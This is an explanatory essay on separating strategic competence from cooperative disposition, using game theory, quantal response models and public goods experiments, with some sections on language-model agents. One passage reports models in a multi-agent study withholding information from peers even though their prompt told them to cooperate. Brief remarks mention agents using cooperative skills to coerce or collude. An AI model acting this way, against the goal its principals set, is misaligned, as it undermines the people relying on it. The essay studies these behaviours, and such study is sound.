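# Telling Strategic Competence from Cooperative Disposition When Agents Interact

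## What can lie behind a failure to cooperate?

Cooperation problems arise when several agents could all do better by acting together, but the gain depends on steps that each has to take separately. Economists have long studied such problems with simple games played for money, and AI researchers now put language models through many of the same games. Both want to learn about a player's strategic competence and cooperative disposition. Strategic competence is the ability to understand a game, predict what others will do and carry out a plan that serves one's goals. Cooperative disposition is the willingness to give something up, or make an effort, for a joint benefit when one understands the situation. A lack of either can lead a player to make the same uncooperative move.

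Suppose two strangers at separate screens each press one of two keys, "cooperate" or "defect", without seeing what the other does. If both cooperate, each earns 3 euros. If both defect, each earns 1. If they choose differently, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator nothing. One of them defects. She may have misread the payoffs and thought that joint defection earns 3 euros each. She may have understood the payoffs but hit the wrong key or, in a longer game, lost track of her plan. Perhaps she would gladly have cooperated with a partner who did the same, but expected the other to defect and did not want to go home with nothing. Or she may have understood everything, foreseen that the stranger would cooperate, and taken the 5 euros because his loss did not matter to her.

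A player may fail to cooperate out of confusion rather than any motive, because she misunderstands how actions lead to payoffs or makes an error in choosing. She may also be indifferent to the joint result, which is a matter of disposition. Or she may expect her partner to defect. Predicting others is part of strategic competence, so a groundless fear of defection points to weak competence. If her prediction is accurate, her failure to cooperate points to no weakness in either competence or disposition, since she was willing to cooperate with a more cooperative partner.

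### Three games

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each player's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. A payoff is what a result is worth to a player, usually money in a laboratory and points in a computer test. A dominant strategy is a choice that gives a player a higher payoff than any alternative, whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player can gain by switching alone.

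The two strangers were playing the prisoner's dilemma. In the table, the first number in each cell is the payoff of the player who chooses the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, defection pays 5 and cooperation pays 3. Against a defector, defection pays 1 and cooperation pays 0. Defection is therefore the dominant strategy for anyone who wants the most money for herself, and joint defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would get 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated. Games in which each player gains by not cooperating, but all do better if all cooperate than if none do, are called social dilemmas. Which strategy is dominant also depends on what a player cares about. Someone who valued the stranger's euros as much as her own would compare totals, which are 6 for cooperating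 against 5 for defecting if he cooperates, and 5 against 2 if he defects, so cooperation would be dominant for her.

All this holds when the players meet only once. Suppose instead that after each round they meet again with probability δ, and that each cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. Steady cooperation earns an expected 3/(1 − δ). Defecting now earns 5 at once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). The two totals are equal at δ = 1/2, so when the chance of another round is at least one half, even a perfectly selfish player has no reason to defect first. Cooperation in a repeated game can therefore come from foresight alone, without a cooperative disposition.

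A known last round undermines cooperation in a repeated game. Both players defect in the final round because nothing follows it, which leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on backwards. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) points out that this reasoning reaches the first round only if each player knows that the other knows the length of the game, and so on, to a depth at least equal to the number of rounds. Players with shallower knowledge of one another may still cooperate to some extent. Here, better strategic reasoning reduces cooperation, so a high rate of cooperation would be a sign of less skill.

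In the stag hunt, cooperation can fail because the players doubt each other. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Dafoe and colleagues give each hunter 1 for a shared stag, 0 for a hare, and −1.2 for going after the stag while the partner hunts hares. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria, since a hunter who switches alone does worse. If a hunter believes the partner will go for the stag with probability p, joining in has an expected payoff of p − 1.2(1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds 6/11, or about 55 percent. Two hunters who understand the game perfectly and would both prefer the stag can therefore still end up with hares if each thinks the other is only 50 percent likely to go for the stag.

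Fear of betrayal fully explains why a player chooses hare in a stag hunt. It does not explain why a player who wants only money defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because she defects whatever she expects the other player to do. Expectations do matter in that game for conditional cooperators, people who cooperate if others do or seem likely to.

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group, and economists have used it more than any other to study giving. In a common version four players receive 20 tokens each. Every player decides in private how many to keep and how many to put into a common pot, and each token in the pot pays 0.4 to all four players, including those who gave nothing. A player who contributes c tokens therefore earns

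20 − c + 0.4 × (total contributions of all four).

In a public goods game with four players who each start with 20 tokens, a token that a player keeps is worth 1 to her. A token she contributes returns 0.4 to each of the four players, so the group receives 1.6 but she is 0.6 worse off. The 0.4 is the marginal per capita return (MPCR), the amount a contributor personally gets back for each unit she puts into the public good. It must be below 1, or contributing would not reduce her own earnings, and above 0.25, or contributing would not increase the group's total. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 32; if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, she ends with 44 and they end with 24 each. Contributing nothing is the dominant strategy for a player who cares only about her own earnings, as defecting is in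 the prisoner's dilemma, but here players can contribute anywhere from 0 to 20 tokens, which leaves more room for partial cooperation and mistakes.

### Capabilities and dispositions

Cooperative AI is the study of how artificial intelligence can help people and machines improve their joint welfare. The 2020 paper by Dafoe and colleagues, which laid out the field's programme, centres on four capabilities that cooperation may require. One of these, understanding, means taking proper account of the consequences of actions, of what others will do, and of the beliefs and preferences behind their behaviour. In the paper's example, two researchers are choosing a problem to work on. One wants problem C and would like company, while the other is happy with either problem as long as they work together. If the second does not know what the first prefers, she may pick problem D, and both end up worse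 off even though both were willing to cooperate.

Communication helps when understanding the payoffs is not enough. In a stag hunt, a hunter who can convince her partner that she will hunt stag gives the partner a reason to do the same, which in turn gives her a reason to keep her word. Talk is less useful where interests clash, because each side has reason to bluff. Commitment can then help. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who can bind herself to cooperate if and only if the other does removes the other's temptation to defect. Institutions are sets of formal or informal rules that change the game itself, for instance by linking one encounter to the next or by altering the payoffs.

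These capabilities concern what agents can achieve with the preferences they have. Dafoe and colleagues take those preferences as given, and leave to AI alignment research the question of how a machine comes to have the preferences its makers intend. They also warn that agents can use the same skills to coerce others. Understanding someone's weaknesses is as useful for threatening them as for bargaining with them, and an agent that can make credible promises can also make credible threats.

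Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, also consider what they call cooperative dispositions. They cite experiments in which learning programs cooperated more in repeated social dilemmas once researchers had built in a dislike of unequal outcomes or more concern for future rewards. They doubt that anyone will always be able to adjust an agent's objectives, and suggest that developers might at least change the data and training to reduce tendencies such as vengefulness or a bias towards seeing every gain as another's loss. Concern for future rewards may well be worth instilling, but it is weak evidence of a cooperative disposition. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a patient egoist cooperates because doing so increases its own long-term reward, which does not show that it would give anything up for others.

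The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* defines capabilities as what a system can do and propensities, or dispositions, as what it tends to do. It also distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism, since an agent that cooperates in every prisoner's dilemma, whoever it meets, is easy to exploit, and few people would want to deploy it. The foundation's course material *Cooperative Agents* says that formally defining a cooperative agent is tricky and still a matter of research.

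### What a disposition means in a language model

A language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to continue a passage. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions. It becomes an agent when software describes a situation to it, carries out its reply as an action, reports the result, and repeats this loop until the task ends. Hammond and colleagues tend to reserve the word "agent" for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, and acknowledge that the boundary is not always clear. In a laboratory game the loop may run only once, with the software describing the payoffs and the model replying with a choice.

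A model receives its goal in the prompt, in ordinary sentences. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) ran groups of ten copies of the same model in which each copy held information that others needed to complete paid tasks. Every copy received the same instruction: "Maximize the system's overall revenue. Cooperate with the other agents to achieve this goal." Sharing information carried no penalty, but a copy earned revenue only from the tasks it submitted itself, so sharing did not change its own score. Several of the models withheld information anyway, which shows that stating a goal in the prompt does not guarantee that a model's choices will serve it.

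The meaning of a defection also depends on the prompt. If the prompt instructs the model to earn as many points as possible for itself, defecting in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is good play and also follows the instruction, so it reveals very little about how the model would choose if the same game were described neutrally.

A model's disposition is a stable pattern in such choices. Across many situations of a certain kind, with the wording varied and the payoffs known, it tends to choose one way. Attributing a disposition to a model implies nothing about what it feels, just as calling glass brittle means only that it would shatter if struck. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines propensities as "systematic tendencies in model behaviour" and measures them by how large an incentive it takes to override them. In one example, a system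 that likes red has to pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds 100 dollars and the blue one 101, even the slightest preference for red leads to the wrong answer, but if the blue pot holds 200, only a strong preference does. The paper also notes that more of a capability does not hurt on a task that calls for it, whereas a propensity can do harm by being too strong or too weak.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) includes a scale for cooperativeness. It runs from −3, a refusal to work with others under any incentive, to +3, an urge to collaborate that no incentive can override. Near zero, moderate incentives in the task can override the tendency. The definition distinguishes the drive to collaborate on shared goals from sociability and one-sided charity, and it assumes that the decision-maker has no capability limits that would distort its answers. This assumption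 matters because a model that cannot follow the task will also give wrong answers. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that many existing tests confuse propensity with capability when the situations vary in difficulty.

It is less clear how stable the pattern is in present models. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) forecasts that later generations will have more persistent dispositions, since a model that is too malleable makes a poor long-term representative in dealings with parties whose goals differ from its own. A tendency seen in testing can also change in use. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) links propensity to deployment conditions and concludes that where an agent may meet any number of unknown counterparties, old measurements become outdated and evaluators have to rely on what the agent is capable of.

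### Why the diagnosis matters

The remedy for a failure to cooperate depends on its cause. A player who has misread the payoffs needs clearer instructions, and one who understands them but plays badly needs practice or training in the missing skill. A player who understands the game but is unwilling to cooperate needs different incentives or, if it is a machine, training towards different goals. A player who expects betrayal may need neither of these changes, and may cooperate once it has a believable promise, a binding contract or a few rounds in which others cooperate.

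Yadav and colleagues found that spelling out the procedure (ask for what you need, send what others ask for, submit at once) roughly doubled the output of models that had trouble carrying out the task. A 10 percent bonus for sharing got models that had been withholding information to share it. Eight models in one artificial environment are limited evidence, and the remedies overlap somewhat, since the bonus also draws attention to sharing and so works partly as an instruction. Still, a developer who had applied the same remedy to every model would have wasted much of the effort.

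The wrong remedy can also do harm, because improving the skills of an agent that was unwilling to cooperate makes it better at defecting. Hammond and colleagues, who sort the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, expect general progress in AI to reduce failures among agents that share a goal, but think it could worsen failures among agents whose goals diverge.

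Cooperation can be misdiagnosed too. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli cites 2024 work reporting that language-model agents of the time were not very strategic or goal-oriented, so their "cooperation" and "defection" may not have reflected any strategic intention. She worries that people will see an agent cooperate and conclude that it is safe, when it is only too inept to exploit its partner.

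## Why does a cooperation rate not reveal the motive?

Suppose someone plays the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with many strangers, for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 euros, and cooperates with 30 percent of them. Players with quite different motives can cooperate at this rate. With a small mathematical model of choice, we can work out which motives could produce it and what else a researcher would have to observe to tell them apart.

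### One rate, three players

If the partner cooperates, cooperating in return costs the player 2 euros and leaves the partner 3 euros better off. If the partner defects, cooperating costs her 1 euro and gives the partner 4 more. A player who believes that her partner will cooperate with probability p therefore expects to give up 1 + p euros and to benefit the partner by 4 − p. Let a be the weight she puts on the partner's money compared with her own, so that a = 0 means she cares only about herself and a = 1 means she cares about both equally. Her gain from cooperating is then

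a(4 − p) − (1 + p).

A flawless chooser would cooperate whenever this number is positive and defect whenever it is negative. Real players are less regular, and economists commonly allow for that with the logit rule, which sets the chance of cooperating at

1/(1 + exp(−L × gain)).

L is the player's precision. At L = 0 she chooses each option half the time, and when L is large she almost always chooses the better one. In between, she makes mistakes, and the less a mistake reduces her payoff, the more often she makes it. When the gain is zero, she cooperates half the time whatever her precision.

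The formula gives a cooperation rate of 30 percent whenever L × gain equals −0.847. This equation has three unknowns (a, p and L), and for any a and p that make the gain negative, some value of the precision L satisfies it.

A careless egoist, for instance, puts no weight on the partner's money (a = 0) and thinks cooperation and defection equally likely (p = 0.5). Her gain from cooperating is −1.5, and with a low precision of 0.565 she cooperates 30 percent of the time by mistake. An altruist with the same belief but a = 0.3 has a gain of only −0.45, and she cooperates 30 percent of the time with a precision of 1.883. A reciprocator puts no weight on the partner's money either, but she values mutual cooperation at an extra 2.5 euros, which adds 2.5p to her gain. She expects only 30 percent of strangers to cooperate, so her gain is −1.3 + 0.75 = −0.55, and with a precision of 1.541 she also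 cooperates 30 percent of the time. The egoist has low strategic competence, while the other two have some cooperative disposition, and the reciprocator would cooperate far more if she trusted people.

Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that the data fit several explanations and more data of the same kind will not narrow them down. Manski (2004) argued in *Measuring Expectations* that observed choices can be consistent with many combinations of preferences and expectations. Researchers usually get round this by assuming that people's expectations are correct. *Inferring decision processes from economic experiments* points out that this is an odd assumption in a game, because it supposes that the subjects already know what the researcher is trying to learn, which is what sort of people the other players are. Without that assumption, an experiment can often still put bounds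 on the answer. If a researcher knew that a player's precision was 1.883 but had no idea what she believed, a cooperation rate of 30 percent would imply a weight *a* between 0.14, if she was sure the other player would defect, and 0.52, if she was sure the other player would cooperate. This range rules out pure selfishness but leaves open whether she cares a little or a lot.

### Changing one thing at a time

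To tell the three players apart, the researcher has to change the situation in a way that affects them differently. The table gives the cooperation rates the model predicts for each player, in percent.

| Situation | Careless egoist | Altruist | Reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| A computer takes the partner's place | 30 | 6 | 12 |
| Player learns that the partner has cooperated | 24 | 11 | 68 |
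| Player learns that the partner has defected | 36 | 59 | 18 |
| All payoffs tripled | 7 | 7 | 7, or under 1 |

The computer in the second row cooperates exactly as often as the player expects a person to, and nobody receives its winnings. The player therefore has no one to be kind to or reciprocate with, so any remaining cooperation is error. Economists have used such computer partners in public goods experiments. The comparison easily identifies the egoist but is much less able to distinguish the altruist from the reciprocator, because with 100 choices from each, a difference between 6 and 12 percent could well be chance.

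Telling each player her partner's move separates the reciprocator from the altruist, because it settles p. The reciprocator's cooperation rate more than doubles when she learns that her partner has cooperated. The altruist's rate falls, and she cooperates most with defectors, because helping a defector costs her 1 euro and gives him 4. This follows from treating altruism as a fixed weight on the other person's money, regardless of what he has done.

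Tripling every payoff does not distinguish the egoist from the altruist. It triples the gain, and therefore L × gain, so both cooperation rates drop from 30 to about 7 percent. The reciprocator's rate drops by the same amount if the value she puts on mutual cooperation also triples, but it falls below 1 percent if that value stays at 2.5 euros. Anyone who accepts the logit rule could have calculated the new rate for the egoist and the altruist from the old one without knowing a, p or L.

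A researcher who combines the right interventions can solve for all three unknowns: the player's precision, her weight on the partner's money (a) and her belief about how often strangers cooperate (p). Suppose the altruist plays a computer that cooperates half the time, and she is told this. Her weight on the partner's money no longer matters and her belief is known, so her cooperation rate of 5.6 percent implies a precision of 1.883. With that precision, the 11.2 percent she shows after learning that a human partner has cooperated implies a = 0.3. Her original rate of 30 percent then implies p = 0.5. The same procedure applied to the reciprocator gives a precision of 1.541, a weight of 0.83 and a belief that 157 percent of strangers cooperate. Because that belief is impossible, a plain weight on the partner's money cannot describe her motive.

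### Quantal response equilibrium

The logit rule describes how a player responds to her beliefs but not where those beliefs come from. The standard way to complete it is quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. In a QRE, every player makes some errors but is more likely to choose better options than worse ones, and each player's beliefs match how often the others actually make each choice. In a prisoner's dilemma among similar players, the p that goes into the formula must therefore equal the cooperation rate the formula produces. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such an equilibrium exists and that, under the logit rule, it approaches a Nash equilibrium as the errors shrink to zero.

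A population of reciprocators like the one above is already in a QRE, since each expects 30 percent cooperation and cooperates 30 percent of the time. The egoist and the altruist are not, because they expect 50 percent cooperation, while partners like themselves would cooperate only 30 percent of the time. Requiring correct beliefs fixes p at 0.3, but different combinations of a and L can still produce the same cooperation rate. An egoist with a precision of 0.65 fits, and so does an altruist with a weight of 0.3 and a precision of 4.46.

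The same trade-off appears in experimental data. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, apply the selfish version of QRE to two experiments in which players met a new partner every round. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, mutual cooperation paid 7, mutual defection 4, lone defection 12 and lone cooperation 0. A precision of 0.4 predicts about 16 percent cooperation, and players cooperated 10 to 20 percent of the time, excluding the first and last rounds. In the experiment by Cooper and colleagues, the corresponding payoffs were 8, 3.5, 10 and 0. The same precision predicts 22 percent, and players cooperated 20 to 25 percent of the time in the later rounds. Selfish players who make mistakes could produce both results, but so could altruists with a weight of 0.3 and a precision of 1.13, who would cooperate about 12 percent of the time in the first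 experiment and 22 percent in the second.

Goeree and colleagues acknowledge that QRE can account for any cooperation rate below one half in a prisoner's dilemma, so a single such game hardly tests it. A rate above one half would rule out selfish players with logit errors. But Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, showed that this depends on the logit rule's assumption that the error attached to each option is an independent draw from the same distribution. An egoist who expects to lose 1.5 euros by cooperating might instead overrate cooperation by 2 euros on 80 percent of occasions and underrate it by 8 euros on the rest. Her errors would average zero, yet she would cooperate 80 percent of the time. Haile and colleagues proved that, without the logit assumption, errors that average zero can reproduce any pattern of behaviour in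 any single game, as long as every option has some chance of being chosen.

Goeree and colleagues reply that applied work does not use errors like these. They add that the model makes firm predictions when researchers fit one version of it to several treatments, which they say is the norm. Haile and colleagues had found that researchers typically estimated a new precision for each treatment, which makes the predictions much less firm. They did not object to QRE itself, and they too thought that the best tests compare behaviour across games while limiting how much the errors can change between them.

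Haile and colleagues' result also implies that if the payoffs are unknown and the errors are this flexible, behaviour in a single game carries no information about the payoffs. They considered this unimportant for laboratory work, where the experimenter sets the payoffs. But the experimenter sets only the money. How much a player values someone else's money is an unknown part of her payoff, so the problem fully applies when the question is about motive.

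### When the assumptions fail

Each intervention in the table works only if it changes just one of the unknowns and if errors are random, but errors caused by confusion often are not. An egoist who mixes up the two rows of the payoff table will think that cooperating earns her 1.5 euros more, and with a precision of 3 she will cooperate 99 percent of the time. Fitting the model to her choices with the right precision and belief would wrongly imply that she values a stranger's euro at 86 cents. Having her play against a computer would reveal the mistake, because she would cooperate just as often.

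Beliefs can depend on preferences. A selfish player may assume that others are selfish too, and in a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) beliefs must match behaviour, which itself depends on preferences. Suppose the extra value that every reciprocator in the population places on mutual cooperation rises from 2.5 to 3.5 euros. If they still put the chance that their partner cooperates at 30 percent, their cooperation rate would rise to about 40 percent. Once their beliefs match one another's behaviour, the rate settles at about 85 percent. Most of that rise comes from greater trust, although the initial change was in the players' preferences.

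Interventions can also change beliefs. If nobody tells the altruist how the computer behaves, she may assume it is certain to defect, in which case she cooperates 13 percent of the time, or certain to cooperate, in which case she cooperates 2 percent of the time. Either way, her rate is far below 30 percent, so the diagnosis still holds in this case.

Precision is the least dependable of the three unknowns. If players' errors grow in proportion to the payoffs, tripling the payoffs cuts L to a third and cooperation stays at 30 percent. *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000) found little experimental support for the logit prediction that scaling up the payoffs changes behaviour. The fit improved significantly once the model allowed players to differ. In other work that Haile and colleagues review, the best-fitting errors change with the scale of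 the payoffs and as players gain experience. Friedman (2019) argues that in two-player games the player who faces the more lopsided payoffs reasons with more strategic sophistication. A researcher who changes the payoffs to learn about a player's motives may therefore also change the player's competence.

Most experiments also pool many people, and *Homogeneity Bias* notes that researchers usually estimate one logit precision for the whole group even though its members probably differ. An average cooperation rate of 30 percent could come from a group in which everyone cooperates 30 percent of the time, or from one in which three people in ten always cooperate and the rest never do. Pooling can also distort the estimate of precision. Suppose half the players are egoists who choose at random and half are egoists who cooperate only 10 percent of the time, all with p = 0.5. Their precisions are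 0 and 1.46, which average 0.73, but a single estimate from the pooled rate of 30 percent would be 0.565, making the group look more error-prone than its average member. The obvious remedy is to observe repeated choices by the same person, provided that she does not learn or tire along the way.

All of this assumes that the player and the researcher have the same game in mind. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, discuss the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. They note that a generous offer points to something other than self-interest only if the player understands that the game is one-shot. They also tried to turn games into everyday stories for testing language models, and used both crowdworkers and a language model to write and judge the stories. For the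 prisoner's dilemma, in the worst case the judges accepted 85 percent of the stories that did not have the right structure. When a language model "cooperates" in a faulty story, the payoffs are unknown as well as the motive, and its choice may not have been cooperation at all.

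## Do people in public goods experiments cooperate from kindness or confusion?

In the public goods game, a player who cares only about her own earnings should contribute nothing, yet most people contribute something. Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, collected 237 published games with 17,940 players. On average, players first contributed 49 percent of their tokens, and contributions then fell by about 2.4 percentage points a round.

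Economists have argued for thirty years about why this happens. One explanation is that most people are conditional cooperators, who start out hopeful and give less once they find that others give little. The other is that many players do not realise at first that contributing costs them money, and gradually learn this as they play.

Mistakes are easy to take for generosity in this game. UC San Diego lecture notes on the debate point out that if the selfish choice is to give nothing, the only possible error is to give something. Someone who picked a number between 0 and 20 tokens at random would give 10 on average and look fairly generous.

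### Paying players by rank

Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, tried to remove the reason to be kind while leaving room for mistakes. In his ordinary game, groups of five played for ten rounds with an MPCR of 0.5. In another version, players made the same decisions but he paid them by rank. The player who contributed least earned 95 cents, the next 87 cents, and so on. The total prize money was fixed, so contributing could not make the group richer, and Andreoni attributed any contributions to confusion.

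Seeing a ranking might change how people behave even if it does not affect their pay. Andreoni therefore showed another group how their contributions ranked but paid them as in the ordinary game. He measured kindness by how much more this group cooperated than the players he paid by rank. Any further cooperation in the ordinary game without rankings could have come from either kindness or confusion. He concluded that about half of all cooperation came from people who understood that they would earn more by giving nothing but gave anyway.

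Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, objected that this left too much unexplained, because about 38 percent of the cooperation in rounds six to ten could have come from either kindness or confusion. The method is also biased towards finding confusion, as Andreoni acknowledged. A player paid by rank can still be kind by letting others finish ahead of her, and the more complicated instructions may confuse people who would have understood the ordinary game.

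### Computers as co-players

Houser and Kurzban kept the ordinary payoffs but replaced the other players with computers for some students. Twenty students at the University of Arizona played in five groups of four, and another 32 each played with three computers. Every student received 50 tokens in each of ten rounds and earned one cent for each token kept. The MPCR was again 0.5. The instructions told students in the computer groups that nothing they did would affect the computers, and before each choice the screen showed how much the computers would contribute that round. A student in one of these groups lost half a cent on each token she contributed, and no other player benefited.

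Students still gave 28.6 percent of their tokens when they played with computers, compared with 52.8 percent when they played with people. If confusion was equally common in both conditions, it accounts for 54 percent of what students gave when they played with people. Answers to a questionnaire afterwards suggest that some students were confused. One explained her choices by writing, "I received a larger payoff by investing in the group exchange," which is impossible at an MPCR of 0.5.

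Contributions in the computer condition fell from 46 percent in the first round to 14 percent in the last. In the human condition they fell only from 62 to 51 percent, and Houser and Kurzban concluded that a reduction in confusion could explain the whole decline. But subtracting one condition from the other in each round implies that kindness grew from 16 to 37 percentage points while total giving fell. It seems more likely that students playing with computers understood the incentives sooner. Houser and Kurzban warned that their reminders about the computers may have made the incentives clearer, in which case the 54 percent is an underestimate.

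The extra giving in human groups may not all have been kindness either. The groups stayed together for ten rounds, so a selfish player with some foresight could have contributed early on to encourage the others to keep contributing.

In the strategy method, each player states in advance how much she would contribute for every average contribution her groupmates might make. With human groupmates, many people are conditional cooperators, who say they would give more if the others gave more, and economists have often read this as a concern for fairness. Ferraro and Vossler (2010), in *The Source and Significance of Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, and Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, later used the method with computer groupmates. According to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, about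 half the participants in both studies were conditional cooperators, although all of them had to answer questions meant to ensure that they understood the instructions. The distribution of types was similar to the one among people playing with people. In the 2016 study, conditional cooperators were also more likely to misunderstand the game than free riders, who gave nothing.

These two studies had only 40 and 72 participants. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, repeated the test with 845 people, who each went through the strategy method once with human groupmates and once with computers that contributed at random. On average, they gave 34 percent of their tokens to human groups and 30 percent to computer groups. Conditional cooperators made up 76 percent of players with humans and 69 percent with computers.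 Only 7 percent gave more to humans who gave more and nothing to computers, as a fair-minded person who understood the game would.

The 7 percent is a strict count, since giving the computers a single token in any of the 21 possible cases ruled a player out. People who played with humans first gave computers 79 percent as much as they gave humans, compared with 97 percent for people who played with computers first. For 64 of the participants, the experimenters filled in every box with a zero, which made giving nothing the easiest choice, but 45 of them changed the entries to give something to the computers.

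### Hiding the game in a black box

In a 2013 study by Burton-Chellew and West, players could put money into a "black box" that returned some money according to a formula they could not see. They were playing a public goods game with other people but did not know it. Live Science reported that they put in about as much as players of the standard game. When the researchers instead made players more aware of how contributions helped the others, contributions fell.

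Kindness cannot explain why people give to a black box, so it is not necessary to produce the usual level of giving. Players of the standard game may still understand it better than players of the black box do. Someone who doesn't know the formula has good reason to try a range of amounts, which may well average about half. A player who knows the rules might also give half because she is torn between her own earnings and the group's.

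The black box is more informative about how people learn. On PsyPost, the researchers described a rule they call payoff-based learning. If a player's earnings go up after she changes her contribution, she keeps going in the same direction, and if they go down, she reverses. This rule helped explain people's choices in all three versions of the game the researchers tested, while a rule in which players judged success by how much the others earned did not.

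A player can learn this way only if she can see the effect of her own choices on her earnings. Burton-Chellew and West measured how much of the possible variation in a player's payoff she controls herself. If m is the MPCR and n the size of the group, each token she contributes costs her 1 − m, and the others can bring her up to m(n − 1) for each token they could give. Her share of control is therefore

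(1 − m) / ((1 − m) + m(n − 1)).

In a group of three with an MPCR of 0.4, a player's own choice accounts for 43 percent of the influence on her payoff. Her share falls to 12 percent in a group of twelve with the same MPCR, and to 11 percent in a group of three with an MPCR of 0.8, so in both cases other people's choices affect her payoff far more than her own does. In a further black-box experiment, Burton-Chellew and West found that contributions fell from 46 to 15 percent over 16 rounds in the setting where players had most control. In the other two settings, contributions ended slightly above 50 percent, with no sign of learning on average. The 237 published games followed the same pattern, with faster declines in smaller groups and at lower MPCRs.

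Kindness could also help produce that pattern. In the formula, 1 − m is also what a token costs the giver, and m(n − 1) is what it brings to everyone else. An altruist who values other people's money at a fraction a of her own will contribute if a is greater than (1 − m)/(m(n − 1)). This threshold is 0.75 in the group of three with an MPCR of 0.4, but only about 0.13 in the other two settings. Payoffs that make learning difficult therefore also make giving cheap relative to what others gain. Burton-Chellew and West tested several prosocial explanations on the published games and found that learning explained the decline best, but learning and kindness are hard to separate in games whose players know the rules. The black box separates them because its players don't know that anyone else benefits.

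### Why contributions decline

Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, tested the two explanations for the decline by varying what players saw after each round. Their 616 participants, at the University of Lausanne, played nine rounds in fixed groups of four, with 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4. Depending on their group, players saw only their own earnings, only the others' contributions, both or neither. Players can be disappointed by the others only if they know what the others contributed, and can learn that contributing does not pay only if they see their own earnings.

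Contributions fell from 49 to 18 percent in groups whose members saw only their own earnings, and from 47 to 29 percent in groups whose members saw only each other's contributions. In groups that saw both, contributions fell about 1.5 points a round faster than in groups that saw only contributions. Players who understood the rules could have worked out their earnings from the contributions, so also seeing their earnings should not have changed how much they gave.

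Burton-Chellew and Guérin call the effect of seeing others' contributions negligible, which is a stronger claim than their results support. Contributions fell by about 1.9 points a round in groups with this information and by about 1.1 points in groups with no information at all. The difference is not statistically significant, but only 21 groups played without information, and the data are also consistent with contributions falling 2.2 points a round faster in groups that can see each other's choices. Disappointment could still play a part in the decline, although a smaller one than many economists had assumed.

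Before and after the main game, each participant played one round with computers that contributed at random. In the first of these rounds, 82 percent of participants contributed something, and the average contribution was 41 percent of their tokens. In the second, the average fell to between 27 and 35 percent, with the largest drop among people who had seen their earnings. Disappointment with other people does not easily explain this drop, because both rounds were played with computers.

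Burton-Chellew and Guérin also asked whether someone who wants to earn as much as possible in a single round should base her contribution on what the others contribute. Only 25 percent correctly answered no. Among people who had seen only their earnings, 26 percent answered correctly, compared with 25 percent of people who had seen nothing. Those who saw their earnings had apparently learned to give less without learning why, as we would expect from trial and error. When asked about their motives, 54 percent said they had wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves, 28 percent to avoid unequal outcomes, and 12 percent to help the group.

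### Explaining the game first

If people cooperate because they are confused, explaining the game should make them cooperate less. In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) gave 93 students in Munich the usual instructions for a game played in groups of three. Each student had 20 points, and each point contributed returned 0.5 points to every group member (an MPCR of 0.5). About half of the students also read a paragraph explaining that they would earn most by contributing nothing, whatever the others did, and that the group would earn most if everyone contributed everything.

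Students who read the paragraph gave an average of 8.0 points in a one-off decision, compared with 9.2 among those who did not. Over ten rounds of a repeated game, the averages were 7.5 and 9.1. Neither difference was statistically significant. The share of conditional cooperators was also similar, at 67 percent with the paragraph and 60 percent without it. Granulo and colleagues concluded that confusion about the best strategies is unlikely to explain why people cooperate.

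With so few students, the experiment could reliably detect only a drop in giving of around 40 percent or more. If half of all giving came from confusion and the paragraph had removed that confusion, the effect would probably have shown up, but a drop of a fifth could easily have been missed. It is also unclear how much confusion the paragraph removed. Students who had read it got 81 percent of the control questions right, against 75 percent for the others, and this difference was again not significant. The advice about the group's income may also have led some people to give more, while the advice about their own income led others to give less. Still, people who had just read that they would earn most by giving nothing gave 40 percent of their points, which suggests that a good deal of the giving was deliberate.

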